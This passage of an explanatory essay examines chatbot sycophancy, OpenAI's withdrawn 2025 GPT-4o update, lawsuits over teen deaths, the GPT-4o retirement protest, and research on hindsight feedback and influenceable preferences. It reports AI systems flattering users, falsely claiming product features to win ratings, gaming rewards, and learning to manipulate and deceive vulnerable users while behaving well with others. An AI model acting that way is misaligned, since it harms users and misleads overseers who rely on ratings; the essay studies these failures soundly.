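Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to return to it. Some called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair". People trusted a reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

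The effects were smallest for real conflicts, possibly because people who have lived through a quarrel already know something about how it turned out and so are harder to persuade. But the experiments do not establish this, because the real conflicts were also fairly minor and the conversations took a different form from the written replies.

The comparison with criticism may also exaggerate the effect of flattery, since some of the difference could come from the criticism. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested 1,099 people with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Both findings may be right, because blame is not the same as willingness to apologise.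 But they suggest caution about how much harm agreement alone can do in a single conversation.

None of the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the advice after seeing its results. Even if they had, many might have had little to report. Someone who decides not to apologise may hear nothing, though a cruel message usually gets an answer. She doesn't find out how her friend would have received an apology, and if the friendship fades over the next year, she can blame the friend's stubbornness. It is therefore particularly hard to learn from experience that advice to do nothing was bad.

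### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial with 1,364 participants. The researchers gave some a chatbot that agreed with them, some a neutral one, and some one that challenged them. A fourth group had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about things they had done or were considering, many of them unwise, such as neglecting their sleep or ending a friendship.

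People with the agreeable chatbot found their conversations more helpful than the others did and felt better after them. They also felt more understood, increasingly so over the weeks. But they became less satisfied with their contact with other people, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral chatbot, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with people. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating.

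If the difference is real, it shows how a bad result can fail to change someone's opinion of the advice. These users could tell that their social lives had become less satisfying. The researchers' analysis linked this to their now feeling almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends and family. But it would be natural for them to conclude that their friends were not very understanding, and to turn to the chatbot for comfort. Their ratings of the chatbot did not reflect a problem.

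In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without being told which was which. Even after comparing them, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but not that its advice was more useful. Each conversation was only three turns long, so their choices reflected first impressions. Developers who rely on such choices can end up with a chatbot that flatters users, as OpenAI did with a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025.

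### Does using a chatbot make people lonelier or better?

Over months, the effects of regular use on a person's life matter more than those of individual pieces of advice. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke to a chatbot, and whether they discussed personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. None of these differences had a detectable effect on participants' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it.

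Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever group they were in. People who were already becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more often, so this doesn't show that heavy use harmed them. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how participants would have fared without one. Participants who trusted the chatbot more, and were more drawn to it, tended to be more dependent on it, so a user's warm opinion of a chatbot isn't a reliable sign that using it is going well for her.

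Opinions of a chatbot can also change before its advice has had time to work. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect on how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed than giving it personal information about the user did. The researchers also found that asking an AI for advice can affect how willing people say they are to ask other people. That matters because a friend may be the first to point out that the advice isn't working.

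There is some evidence that people can reject bad advice before living with the results. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI gave poor reasons for it. But this protects people only when they can see that the reasons are poor. If a chatbot's account of a quarrel flatters someone, its reasons may sound excellent to that person.

Some chatbots help people. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, while the others stayed on a waiting list. Among depressed people who used it, depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, a clearly larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. Participants knew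 which group they were in, so hope may account for part of the benefit, as with placebos. But the standard depression questionnaire covers particular symptoms, including poor sleep and appetite, so it provides better evidence than whether users liked the chatbot.

The Therabot result is compatible with the British trial. Therabot's users had symptoms that could improve, and they had weeks with a chatbot designed to treat them. The British participants came from the general population and had one conversation with a general-purpose chatbot. A resident who is depressed might benefit from something like Therabot, but that would be little evidence of whether an ordinary chatbot is a good substitute for her visitors.

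### The manager's letter

A bad result may change the manager's opinion of the advice to write to the daughter, depending on what happens next and what else the chatbot has told him. Suppose she phones the morning after the letter arrives and angrily reads his sentences back to him. Her reaction is quick, plainly about the letter, and not shaped by the chatbot. He will probably regret taking the advice, as many of the Claude users regretted the messages they sent.

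If the chatbot had advised him to ignore her complaint, there might have been no phone call. She might have visited less often and moved her mother to another home in the spring. By then he could have explained the move in several other ways, such as by the fees or the distance. To learn whether ignoring complaints drives families away, he would have to compare what happened after complaints he answered with what happened after those he didn't.

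Prompt and obvious anger might not change his mind either. If months of conversation had convinced him that relatives who complain are out to damage the home, he would take the phone call as proof, like the users who treated ordinary events as proof of a plot. Further calls would make him surer. It would help if he had written down beforehand how he expected a well-meaning daughter to respond.

The chatbot might instead have changed what he cares about, so that he now puts the smooth running of the home above the goodwill of families. He would then understand that the letter had upset her, but could still give the advice a thumbs up. Only someone at the home who still cares that she is angry, such as the night carer, would count her anger as a bad result.

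## Have people harmed by chatbots changed how chatbots behave?

A chatbot's developer also has to hear about a bad result and care about it before the chatbot will change. Three disputes since 2024, all involving GPT-4o, show how often that has happened. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model until August 2025. Users complained that it flattered them, parents blamed chatbots for their children's deaths, and other users protested when OpenAI took GPT-4o away.

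### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, 2025). The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for that investigation.

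OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. Some score an answer for being correct, helpful or safe, and others for whether users like it. The model's behavior depends on the weight each signal gets. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

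OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Four employees told the Times that these users were more likely to come back to the new version daily. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines discouraged it. The company followed the users' ratings rather than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

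Once everybody had the update, OpenAI's most vocal users began mocking it. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an older version. The restoration took about a day, and the episode lasted less than a week.

The users whose complaints brought this about could see that the flattery was absurd, but people who believed it were less likely to complain. Since March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been getting emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into these messages, so someone at OpenAI treated enthusiasm as a possible sign of trouble. The Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of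 whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not establish that the chatbot caused the crises, but thumbs-up ratings cannot record outcomes like these.

For people like these, the correction was slower and less complete. OpenAI went back to a late-March version, which Altman had also described as too sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August.

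OpenAI was under pressure from public ridicule and from competitors, but the families had not yet sued it. It already disapproved of sycophancy on paper, so it did not need to adopt a new value, but it gave the existing one more weight. It promised to test models for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users seemed to like the model. It also admitted that it had paid too little attention to how many people wanted deeply personal advice, a use that had grown as "AI and society have co-evolved".

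OpenAI still cared about how often people came back. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A spokesperson said OpenAI watches whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful to them. That may often be true, but people had also returned more often to the update that OpenAI withdrew.

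### Parents in court and in the Senate

In September 2025, three parents testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14, after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam had died by suicide at 16, after months of confiding in ChatGPT. A mother from Texas, who testified as Jane Doe, said her son had begun to harm himself after using Character.AI and was living in a treatment centre. All three families had sued, alleging that the chatbots had drawn their sons away from their families and encouraged their worst thoughts.

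| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI, which announces new safety features |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Parents testify in the Senate; OpenAI introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s |
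| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI |

The Raines had thought ChatGPT was a study tool, and they searched Adam's phone after his death for signs of bullying. Their account of the conversations relies on the transcripts, which other people can check, rather than on their memory. By the family's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did.

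A transcript cannot show what Adam would have done without the chatbot. OpenAI has denied in court that it was responsible for his death and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company had earlier acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that families were still pressing their claims against OpenAI in San Francisco in November 2026.

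Parents can't use transcripts as evidence if companies withhold them. Garcia told the senators that Character.AI's owner had called her son's last messages trade secrets and that she had still not seen them. Doe said the company had forced her case into private arbitration, arguing that her son, at 15, had accepted a contract that limited the company's liability to $100. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, said he had invited the companies and none had come.

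Raine also objected to the way OpenAI learns from experience. He said that on the day Adam died, Altman had spoken publicly in favour of releasing AI systems and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". "Low stakes for who?" Raine asked. Dewey also thought people have to act on a value to find out what is wrong with it. But OpenAI's users had not agreed to be part of a test, just as Mill had not agreed to his father's experiment.

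#### What the companies changed

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors 13 months after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son died. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. On the day of the Senate hearing, it announced plans to estimate users' ages so that it could give teenagers a more restricted chatbot. The timing suggests the families' actions mattered a good deal to these changes. They cannot have caused every change, though, because OpenAI released the less validating GPT-5 shortly before the Raines sued. Its staff were already working on the problem after the April update, the strange emails and the company's own research on heavy users.

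The new protections did not always work. In written answers after the hearing (*Questions for the Record*, 2025), Raine cited a Washington Post columnist who had bypassed the parental controls within minutes. A year later, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said some protections in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

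#### What lawmakers and prosecutors did

Garcia also campaigned for California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. A company must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a published procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give the state some evidence that does not depend on users' complaints. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred children from using many companion chatbots.

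Congress has moved more slowly. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in April 2026, seven months after the hearing, Garcia, the Raines and another parent wrote to leading senators before a committee session on the GUARD Act. The bipartisan bill would restrict AI companions for minors.

State attorneys general then took up similar complaints. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and the Canadian province of British Columbia sued in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October. These eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

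The eight states' lawsuits are not independent findings, because the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. OpenAI replies that it has built strong protections for young people. It says that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning or getting things done, as Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Even if these figures are accurate, they may not reflect the teenagers the lawsuits describe, since an average can hide a few people who talk to ChatGPT all night. The states' allegations may also be out of date, since all the incidents could have happened before OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers, according to Fortune.

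The companies had reasons to act besides sympathy for the families. Lawsuits bring bad publicity and are expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about social media and children. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI would have done if the parents had written letters instead of suing.

Testimony affected what politicians cared about. Senator Richard Durbin said that when families came to tell their stories, "what was an issue far away came close to home". It is less clear that the companies' values changed. Most of their new rules treat children differently from adults. In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that adults would soon be able to use a friendlier ChatGPT and have erotic conversations with it.

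A chatbot company's voluntary rules may not last if the company is sold. After Character.AI's owner went bankrupt, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned in October 2026 that a buyer could reverse the platform's voluntary limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company planned to auction the platform on 1 December. The sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of the chats, according to Constantin's *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (2026).

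### Grief for GPT-4o

Raine's only request to the senators was that OpenAI withdraw GPT-4o if it could not guarantee that ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI had withdrawn the model a month earlier for other reasons, and thousands of users had demanded it back.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 without giving users a choice. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model permanently, and it did so on 13 February. Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that one woman told the BBC she had cried over the "death" of her AI husband.

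In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts, but they were not clearly more likely to express grief. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate.

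In a larger study covering the months up to March 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42% included a call for access to the model. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to categorize the posts. The percentages are provisional because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

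#### Did they lose something good?

These users' grief may be evidence that they had lost something good. Some said GPT-4o had calmed them when they were depressed, and one called it a partner in a creative business. The chatbot produced their attachment, just as living with her husband produced a widow's love, and nobody discounts her grief for that reason. Critics who call the users addicted or delusional may be repeating the mistake of doctors who thought disabled people could not really be content. In Wu's study, about 13% of the posts that made demands objected to this kind of dismissal.

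The grief may also come from the influence we want to check. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked and chosen between versions partly by how many people came back. Nobody had adjusted the widow's husband this way. Someone who has talked for a year to a chatbot that keeps praising her may find a more honest one cold, even if it is better for her. *The New York Times* reported that experts considered GPT-5 safer, while some users felt they had lost a friend.

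Two studies favour this second interpretation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, concludes that the newer models, which users had called cold and robotic, were as empathetic as the older ones. It treats the protest as a grief reaction rather than a rational judgment of what the new models could do. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that regulators may therefore have only a short time to act before attachment to a model becomes widespread. But equal empathy would not show that the models were equally good companions, and users can miss one model without thinking the others are unkind.

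The grief is good evidence that GPT-4o mattered to these users and that losing it suddenly hurt them, but much weaker evidence that their lives were better with it. The complaint about having no choice is easier to accept, because it does not depend on whether the attachment was healthy. A care home that had let a resident come to rely on a chatbot every evening would owe her some warning before removing it, even if installing it had been wrong.

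The protesters' testimony also has to be weighed against the families'. The people who posted were alive and still attached to the model. Adam Raine had been attached to it too, and he might well have praised it if he had posted about it in his last months. Neither group can speak for the other, and GPT-4o may have comforted many people while harming some.

#### A test that nobody planned

For six months after August 2025, paying users could try both GPT-4o and its successors. A care home might similarly test a resident's contentment by offering new options. When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which suggests most people either preferred the newer models or didn't care enough to switch.

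The figure is hard to interpret because users who did not pay could not choose GPT-4o, and those who chose it did not always get it. Wu notes that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that it could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. The people who stayed with GPT-4o may have been those it helped most or those who depended on it most, and the number of users doesn't show which.

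In 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, far sooner than the families got protections for children. Restoring an old model is much easier than making a new one safe, but OpenAI also risked losing subscription revenue. When it retired GPT-4o in 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and did not reverse the decision despite protests. By then it faced several lawsuits over deaths that named GPT-4o, although its announcement did not mention them. OpenAI said the protesters' feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a warmer or more enthusiastic style. Adding those options did not settle whether the protesters were right to miss the old model's style.

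To find out, somebody would have needed to ask the protesters how they were sleeping, how their work was going and how often they saw other people, both before they lost GPT-4o and some months afterwards. Recovery would not prove that they had lost nothing, since people also recover from the death of a friend. But the case for keeping GPT-4o would look weaker if most of them were sleeping better and seeing more of their friends by the summer, and stronger if they were lonelier and more depressed. Lai and Wu studied only what people posted, so their results do not show which happened.

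## How could AI developers learn from how things turn out?

Following users for months might have shown whether they were better off without GPT-4o, but doing so is slow and expensive. Developers want feedback that depends on an answer's results and still arrives in time for the next round of training. One option is hindsight feedback, in which people rate an AI system's answer after seeing the results of acting on it.

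### Rating the advice after the purchase

A chatbot can earn a high immediate rating by giving advice that makes the user too hopeful about how things will turn out. In *RLHS* (short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this incentive by showing raters an outcome before they rated the advice.

Their main test takes place in an imaginary online shop. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, say, and wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot can see the features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask. Training then goes through these steps:

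1. The customer talks to the chatbot.
2. She buys one of the televisions, or nothing.
3. A language model simulates what happens next and tells her, for example, whether the television she bought has 8K resolution.
4. She says whether she prefers this chatbot's service to that of a rival shop.
5. The researchers train the chatbot to give more answers of the kind she preferred.

Ordinary feedback leaves out the third step. A language model also played the customer, so no human rated anything during training. As a check, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the model's judgments matched the majority's in all ten.

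The researchers also scored how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product. A small model trained on immediate ratings got an average rating of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' purchases averaged −0.71 because it had learned to claim features that the products lacked. When the model was trained on hindsight ratings instead, its average rating was only 0.41, but the purchases averaged 0.18.

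Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two chatbots for about five minutes. After the participants rated the chatbot, those who had bought something learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
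| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of purchases | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Only the second ratings showed a difference between the two chatbots. That is good evidence for waiting before asking users for ratings, at least when the advice makes a factual claim that they can later check. But the participants only heard about the outcome and did not live with it. The researchers had also told them what to want, such as 8K resolution, so the chatbots could not change that. Outside the study, a chatbot could change what its users want, for example by persuading a care home resident that company doesn't matter.

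Acting on advice may also lead people to judge it more favorably. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people who have made a choice often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their preferences were already weak. A manager who has defended the chatbot for a year may therefore judge it more favorably in hindsight than its results justify.

Hindsight also tends to cover only the option someone chose. In one case that Liang and colleagues count as a failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and did not mention that another, for $770, had them too. She learned that her purchase met her requirement, but not that she had overpaid. Similarly, residents who rate their evenings with the chatbot after a year may do so accurately, but they will not find out how a year of visits would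 have gone.

### When an AI supplies the outcome

Liang and colleagues argue that outcomes simulated by one AI system can help correct another because the simulator does not need to see the conversation. The simulator can be wrong, but its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the user. The team tested this by using the chatbot's own small model as the simulator. The average score of purchases fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than the −0.71 from immediate ratings.

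In the shop, though, the simulator does little more than look up a feature in a table. There is no table for how lonely a resident will be next winter, so a simulator would have to guess, and it might wrongly predict that old people soon get used to evenings alone. Training would then favour advice to leave them alone, even if no single answer deceived anyone. If the simulator had learned about old age from the same conversations as the chatbot, its forecast would also reflect the value it was supposed to test.

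*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that this worry is realistic. It calls a simulator exploitable if the simulator ranks one course of action above another that would turn out better in the real world. It proves that this is practically unavoidable when a system can choose from a large enough range of behaviour. It also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead a system can plan while avoiding a milder form of the problem. This is little help for testing values, because their effects may take years to appear.

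*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent practised on a simulated user whose replies varied little. The agent's training scores stayed high, but its performance with other models in the user's role got worse because it had learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from that one simulator. Making the simulated user's replies more varied helped. Updating the simulator's predictions may help too. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), one model proposed changes and another predicted their results. Early in training, a fixed predictor was about as reliable as an updated one, but it became less reliable as the first model changed.

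*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers some evidence on the other side. The researchers took 441 pairs of plans that a model had written. Both plans in a pair were for the same task, but a simulator had rewarded only one. When asked, the model could not reliably tell which plan would score higher. The researchers take this as a sign that its successful plans were not just tricks aimed at the simulator. This is fairly weak evidence, because training can reinforce a trick that a model cannot identify when asked.

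Developers can also use real but limited hindsight. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on what users write next. If a user asks for only a yes or no and then has to repeat the request, her second message shows what was wrong with the first answer. Such messages are easy to collect and come from real people, but users send most of them before they have acted on the advice.

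### Rewards that come from the world

Developers would not need a simulator if they could base rewards on what actually happens. Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI agents should learn mainly from such rewards, by trial and error. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. They say a system trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would have a health assistant learn instead from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a tutor from exam results.

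Silver and Sutton call these "grounded" rewards, and they say people can supply some of them. A user's report of how a cake tasted or how bad her headache is would count, because it describes a consequence of the advice instead of predicting one. But their list of possible signals is broad, and includes profit and likes as well as hunger and error rates. A like is grounded in their sense because it is an event in the world, but it is also easy to influence, and this sort of approval helped make GPT-4o flatter its users.

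No single signal captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a second network that selects and combines signals to suit her goal. If she asks to get fitter, it might reward the agent for some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. The network then adjusts the combination according to how satisfied she is. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward gradually in this way, much as people change a target when they see others gaming it. But they say that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. They add that learning from physical events takes time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement.

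Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that this would fail catastrophically with very capable agents. He points to a boat-racing game in which an AI player scored points by going round in circles instead of finishing the course. Similarly, a powerful enough agent rewarded for someone's fitness might force her to exercise. He argues that her feedback would not solve this, because she would only be choosing among possible rewards, and the available combinations of heart rate, sleep and steps could all lead to something terrible if an agent pursued them hard enough. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix such problems as they appear for a while, but he expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the fixes and plan around them.

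His worst cases concern future agents, but a simpler failure could happen in a care home now. If a developer rewarded a chatbot for how long residents sleep, it could learn to advise staff to give them sleeping pills. The staff would enjoy the quiet nights and might well report being satisfied, so the feedback meant to correct the reward would instead support it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied simpler failures of this kind in small test environments. It concludes that they are a structural consequence of training capable models on stand-ins for what people want, and that standard technical fixes may not remove them.

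*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post by another critic, agrees that AI systems need signals based on what happened but argues that rewards are only part of experience. People also learn from one another through language. A drop in a resident's sleep shows that something may be wrong, but if she says that her evenings got worse when her friend moved to another floor, the staff know what to try.

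### Ratings from a person the system has changed

Asking for ratings in hindsight corrects a user's mistaken predictions, but this approach assumes that she still wants what she wanted before. Liang and colleagues state this assumption in a proof about how long to wait before asking for a rating. Suppose each week counts for 90% as much as the week before, and the best possible week is worth one point more than the worst. A comparison of two chatbots that stops after 10 weeks can then be wrong by up to about 3.1 points out of a possible 10, while one that stops after 50 weeks can be wrong by only about 0.05. A long enough wait can make the error as small as desired, provided that the user's preferences do not change in the meantime.

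In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when people's preferences change. The usual mathematical model uses one fixed reward function to score everything that happens. In their model, the function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI system's actions can alter. The same event can then have different scores, depending on which version of the person is judging it.

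In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would give the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who gives each later one a score of 100, so three in a row total 100. A system that adds up the scores he gives at each moment will do best by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. If Bob instead rates everything at the end, converting him raises the system's score after a single step, because by then he no longer minds having been shown the first one. Carroll and colleagues say that final ratings give a system "carte blanche" to influence people.

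The numbers don't show that this influence is bad, because they could equally describe a case where Bob dreaded joining a choir and then came to love it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and find a serious fault in each. The table applies five of them to a resident who has used the chatbot for a year.

| Whose preferences judge the year | What can go wrong |
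|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Training rewards making her easier to please |
| Hers at the end of the year | Her earlier objections no longer count at all |
| Hers at the beginning | The chatbot may hold her to views she has good reason to give up |
| Those she would have had without the chatbot | She loses any improvement it could have brought, and nobody can observe these preferences directly |
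| All the preferences she could come to have, none of which may judge her worse off than without the chatbot | Often only doing nothing passes |

The last rule, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is to pick the best action among those that pass. They admit it is very cautious. But its standard of comparison, how people would fare if the system did not exist, is useful because researchers can sometimes test whether people are better off than that.

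Later work has shown the same danger in experiments with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who would reward it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average rating, or a random check of a few conversations, could easily miss this.

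Kanwal and Tran build on Carroll and colleagues' model and conclude that developers should govern how an AI system changes people's preferences over time. They want these changes to rest on good evidence and have people's endorsement on reflection, with limits on manipulation. That seems sensible, but a year of conversation with the system can also shape what someone endorses on reflection.

### How much is one resident's report worth?

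A calculation with invented numbers shows how influence weakens the evidence from residents' reports. Suppose the care home's arrangement is either good or bad for the residents, and each resident either reports favourably or complains. The chance that a resident reports favourably is 80% if the arrangement is good and 20% if it is bad.

The strength of a report is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A favourable report is four times as probable if the arrangement is good as if it is bad, so its likelihood ratio is 4. If the manager initially thought good and bad were equally likely, one favourable report should make him 80% confident that the arrangement is good, and one complaint should make him 80% confident that it is bad.

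Now suppose that influence makes a share *m* of all reports favourable whatever the truth is. The likelihood ratio of a favourable report becomes

(*m* + 0.8(1 − *m*)) / (*m* + 0.2(1 − *m*)).

If *m* is a half, this is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. If *m* is nine-tenths, it is 0.98 / 0.92, or about 1.07, and a favourable report should raise the manager's confidence only from 50% to about 52%.

Complaints remain just as strong as evidence, because this kind of influence removes the same share of them from a good home as from a bad one. A complaint is still four times as probable if the arrangement is bad. Suppose *m* is nine-tenths and the home has 30 residents, of whom 28 are favourable and two complain. A manager who ignored the influence would be almost certain that the arrangement was good. If he allowed for it, and the residents' reports were otherwise independent, he should think this only about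 27% likely, because the two complaints outweigh the 28 favourable reports.

This protection fails if influence produces complaints whether or not they are justified, as a hostile rumour might, or if it suppresses complaints mainly where the arrangement is bad. The loneliest residents may talk to the chatbot most, for instance, and a manager with something to hide has more reason to discourage criticism.

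| Influence on reports | A favourable report counts | A complaint counts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 1 for the arrangement | 4 to 1 against |
| Makes half of all reports favourable | 1.5 to 1 for | 4 to 1 against |
| Makes nine-tenths of all reports favourable | 1.07 to 1 for | 4 to 1 against |
| Turns half of all reports into complaints | 4 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Turns 90% of complaints into favourable reports, but only if the arrangement is bad | 1.15 to 1 against | 2.5 to 1 for |

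In the last case, residents complain 20% of the time if the arrangement is good and only 8% of the time if it is bad. A complaint is then evidence that the home is good, because it suggests that people there can complain. This reversal happens once influence suppresses more than three-quarters of the complaints in a bad home and none in a good one. Williams and Carroll's models behaved somewhat like this, since they manipulated only the users on whom manipulation worked.

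A developer who reads this table might decide to count complaints heavily in training. That would give the chatbot a strong incentive to prevent complaints, and talking residents out of complaining may be easier than improving their evenings. Developers need evidence besides the reports to know which row of the table applies.

### Comparing with life without the chatbot

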